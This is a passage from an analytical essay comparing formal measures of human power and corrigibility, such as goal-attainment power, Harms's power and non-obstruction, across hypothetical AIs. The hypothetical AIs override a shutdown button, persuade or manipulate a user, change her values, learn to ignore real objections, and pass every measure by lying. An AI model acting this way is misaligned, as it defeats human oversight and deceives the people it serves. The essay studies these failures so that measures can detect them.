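The overrider and the stubborn AI get the same scores because they would do the same thing whichever button she pressed. Halpern's definition of causation distinguishes them because it lets us hold the override at "not used", as in the Rome booking.

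### Changing her values

The other measures depend on what would have happened if she had wanted something else. For goal-attainment power, the table uses ζ = 2, treats the two plans as her only possible goals and ignores delays. For Harms's power, the plan she favors has value 1 and the other has value 0.

| AI | Goal-attainment power | Harms's power | With the similarity term | Non-obstructive? |
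|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 bit | ½ | ½ | Yes |
| Stubborn | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | No |
| Mind reader | 1 bit, if it can read the goal we set | 0 | 0 | Only if it detects every change of mind |
| Persuader | −0.03 bits | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coin flipper | −1 bit | 0 | 0 | No |
| Value changer | 1 bit | ½ | ¼ | Yes by her new values, no by her old ones |
| Overrider | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | No |

With the persuader, she has a 99% chance of getting plan A if she wants A and a 1% chance of getting plan B if she wants B. Her goal-attainment power is log₂ (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ −0.03 bits. With the coin flipper, each chance is ½, so her power is log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Ngo's plain average is ½ in both cases, as it is with the stubborn AI. The coin flipper ranks last on goal-attainment power only because setting ζ = 2 favors reliability, and the stubborn AI is reliable about plan A.

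The mind reader gets the maximum score if it can read whatever goal we give her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* excludes such mind reading by design, because in its model the robot's behavior can depend on the state of the world and on people's past actions, but not directly on their goals. A mind reader that had already settled on plan A from an earlier reading would give her a score of 0 bits, because she could no longer get plan B.

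Harms's formula rules out the mind reader without any such restriction, as it did the servants who ignored Queen Alice's orders. The persuader and the coin flipper also score 0, because her values make no difference to what she presses. The obedient AI always gives her the plan she favors when she gives the order, and does so half the time when a random person gives it, so her power is 1 − ½ = ½.

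Neither of Harms's repairs changes this ranking. Dropping the subtracted term adds ½ to every score for power, and drawing a third set of values leaves the scores the same. The flaw that made the repairs necessary can't show up in this example, because neither plan is bad by everyone's standards the way the rotten meal was.

### The AI that changes what she wants

Neither measure of power detects the value changer, because setting her goal by hand overwrites the AI's change to it, just as setting the button by hand overwrites persuasion.

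One remedy is to judge the result by the goal she had before the AI acted. She would then get plan A if she started out wanting A, but never plan B if she started out wanting B, so her power would be 0 bits. This test would also count against an AI that helps someone grow out of a goal.

Harms addresses this with the similarity term, which compares her likely values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Without the AI, she would favor each plan with probability ½, but the value changer makes her favor A with probability 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is ln 2, so the similarity is e^(−ln 2) = ½. If the buttons do nothing when the AI does nothing, the score is ½ × ½ = ¼.

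The score of ¼ depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. In the other direction, the divergence would be infinite and the score would be 0. Even at ¼, the value changer scores higher than every AI in the table except the obedient one.

Persuasion is also hard to distinguish from a change of values. Suppose an AI talks to the person for an hour, and she then presses A and gets it. If she still values B more, Harms's formula treats the AI as a persuader and gives it a score of 0. If she has come to value A more, the score is ¼. An observer would see the same conversation and the same press in both cases, so whoever calculates the score has to decide which of her attitudes count as values.

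In discussing his formula, Harms imagined that on a Monday he wanted to become, by Tuesday, someone who wants to exercise, but didn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust was unjustified. An AI that only did what he wanted might change him anyway. The similarity term can't make this distinction because it penalizes requested and unrequested changes alike.

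### What non-obstruction assumes about her

We can apply Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction by letting plan A mean that the AI keeps running and plan B mean that it shuts down. Running is worth +1 to her if she favors A and −1 if she favors B, and shutdown is worth 0. Their theorem reduces the test to obedience and vigilance, as long as each change of mind preserves vigilance.

The stubborn AI and the overrider fail because they disobey. If she came to favor B and always pressed B, they would keep running and she would get −1.

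The mind reader also disobeys, but the harm is harder to find. As long as it reads her correctly, she never does worse than she would if it shut down. But if she turns against plan A in a way that it misses, she always presses B while it still reads her as wanting A half the time, so she gets −½ on average.

The persuader obeys, so the verdict depends on vigilance. The human should press B when she favors B, but 99% of the time she doesn't. On average, she does as well as she would under shutdown, because her gains when she favors A cancel her losses when she favors B. If plan A lost her 2 instead of 1 whenever she favored B, her average would be ½ × 0.99 × 1 − ½ × 0.99 × 2 ≈ −0.5, and the AI would be obstructing her. With the coin flipper, the same change would make her average −¼.

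These verdicts assume that she knows which plan she favors when she presses. If the persuader had confused her so badly that the two plans looked equally good on the information she had, she would count as vigilant whichever button she pressed. The persuader would then pass, because the change that exposed it would no longer preserve vigilance, and the theorem covers only changes that do. An AI that would fail the test for persuading someone against her known wishes can therefore pass by first making her unsure of them.

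For the value changer, the verdict depends on whether the formula computes utility from her new values or her old ones. Running is always worth +1 under her new values, so she has no reason to ask for shutdown. Under her old values, she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she should. The definition compares running the AI with shutting it down, and shutting it down after it has changed her values doesn't change them back.

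### What each formula holds up for comparison

These formulas all evaluate an AI by its effects, so none requires knowing the AI's intentions. They differ in what they vary, how they assume the person will behave, and what they compare the result with.

| Measure | What it varies | How the person behaves | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Her action | As she did, except for the action changed | What actually happened |
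| Empowerment | Her action | In whatever way carries the most information | None |
| Effective empowerment | Nothing, since it relies on variation already present | As she actually does | None |
| Goal-attainment power | Her goal | As a model predicts for each goal | None |
| Harms's power | Her values, apart from the wishes the AI can read | As a model predicts for each set of values | Orders from random values |
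| Harms's full score | The same, and the AI's policy | The same | The null policy |
| Non-obstruction | Her utility and how she makes requests | As specified for each change | The AI shut down |

The model of her behavior can matter as much as the formula. Goal-attainment power detects the persuader only if the model predicts that persuasion will work on her. If the model assumes that she always presses the button for the plan she wants, her chance of getting it is 100% for either plan, and the persuader scores 1 bit. An AI that underestimated its own influence would therefore overestimate her power.

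Varying what people want is also tricky. *Stop button* proposes comparing what happens if a person tries to press an AI's stop button with what happens if nobody tries. A follow-up, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, describes the aim as rewarding the AI for a causal link between what people want and what they get. In its main example, an AI orders food for a meetup. In each round of training, the designers secretly choose a food, have the participants talk about wanting it, and reward the AI if they get it.

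If we trained our seven AIs this way, the persuader and the coin flipper would both get the maximum score. The designers decide what the person says, so persuasion can't change it, and both AIs then obey her. The method is meant to vary what she wants, but it also fixes what she does, much like setting the button by hand. The training therefore gives an AI no incentive either to persuade her or to refrain.

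The follow-up raises a different problem, which is that real people react to the AI's suggestions. Someone might object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After this happens a few times, the AI can infer that the objections depend on its own suggestions. In training, it learned to treat what people say as evidence of the food the designers had secretly chosen. Objections it provoked itself are not evidence of that, so it has no reason to heed them.

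Training might not teach the AI to avoid this inference. Although nobody reacts to the AI in training, participants would sometimes seem to by coincidence. If each coincidence has a one-in-ten chance, five in a row would occur about once in 100,000 times. An AI that stopped listening after five would lose almost nothing in training but would soon ignore real people. The follow-up suggests that a stop button might avoid this problem, since the AI would shut down at the first sign that anyone wanted it to. Ordering dinner takes longer, which gives the AI more chances to notice that people are reacting to it.

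### Informing and steering

One objection to all these tests is that every adviser influences people's choices, even one who only mentions the time of the last bus. A useful definition therefore has to distinguish informing someone from steering her.

Suppose the person with the two buttons doesn't know much about the plans. Left alone, she has a 60% chance of pressing the button for the plan she would favor if she knew more. One AI describes both plans accurately, which raises that chance to 90%. Another AI steers her into pressing A 80% of the time, whichever plan she would favor if she knew more. Both AIs then carry out the plan she picks.

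| | On her own | Informed | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of presses the AI must have changed | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| How often she gets the plan she would favor | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information in actual behavior | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Goal-attainment power | −0.47 bits | 0.70 bits | −0.56 bits |
| Harms's power | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

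A rule that penalized any influence on her press could treat the two AIs alike, since each may have changed 30% of her presses. The measures that vary her values distinguish them, because accurate information strengthens the link between what she would favor and what she presses, while steering breaks it. Similarly, telling users when the last bus leaves leads those who need it to go home and makes no difference to those who live next door.

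This test can give the wrong result when the goals are badly described. Suppose the plans are two routes to the same town, and the AI truthfully warns her that the bridge on route B has collapsed. She now presses A whichever route she liked better. If her possible goals are "take route A" and "take route B", the warning lowers her goal-attainment power from 1 bit to 0, so the warning looks like steering. If her goal is to reach the town, the warning raises her chance of getting there from 50% to 100%. An AI scored on the first pair of goals would score higher by not mentioning the bridge.

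An AI can also pass the test by lying. Suppose it works out which plan she would favor, invents a story about the other plan so that she always presses the button for the one she would favor, and then obeys her. If it always judges her preference correctly, every measure in the first two tables gives it the same score as the obedient AI. Her values determine which button she presses, and the button determines the outcome, even though her values affect her choice through the AI's lie. Anyone who objects to this needs a separate requirement of honesty, because the formulas measure only the result, not how the AI influenced her.

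Turner has suggested another way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. He adapted empowerment to measure how much a human can change an AI's later policy, taking the maximum over all the policies the human is capable of adopting. In his toy example, a human and an AI are choosing a color for a room. Persuasion by the AI defeats a casual attempt to choose the other color but not a determined one. Manipulation succeeds with some fixed probability, however determined the human is. This measure therefore lowers the AI's score for manipulation but not for persuasion.

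By this standard, the 99% figure isn't enough to tell whether our persuader manipulates anyone. It manipulated her if no decision she could have made would have led her to press B, and otherwise it only persuaded her. But taking the maximum brings back a weakness of ordinary empowerment, because someone who could resist but never does gets the same score as someone who resists whenever she should.

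Turner also described honest persuasion as offering true facts and considerations without filtering them. No adviser can do that literally, because there are too many true facts about any two plans. A chatbot has to choose which to mention, and to choose well it needs some idea of what its user cares about.
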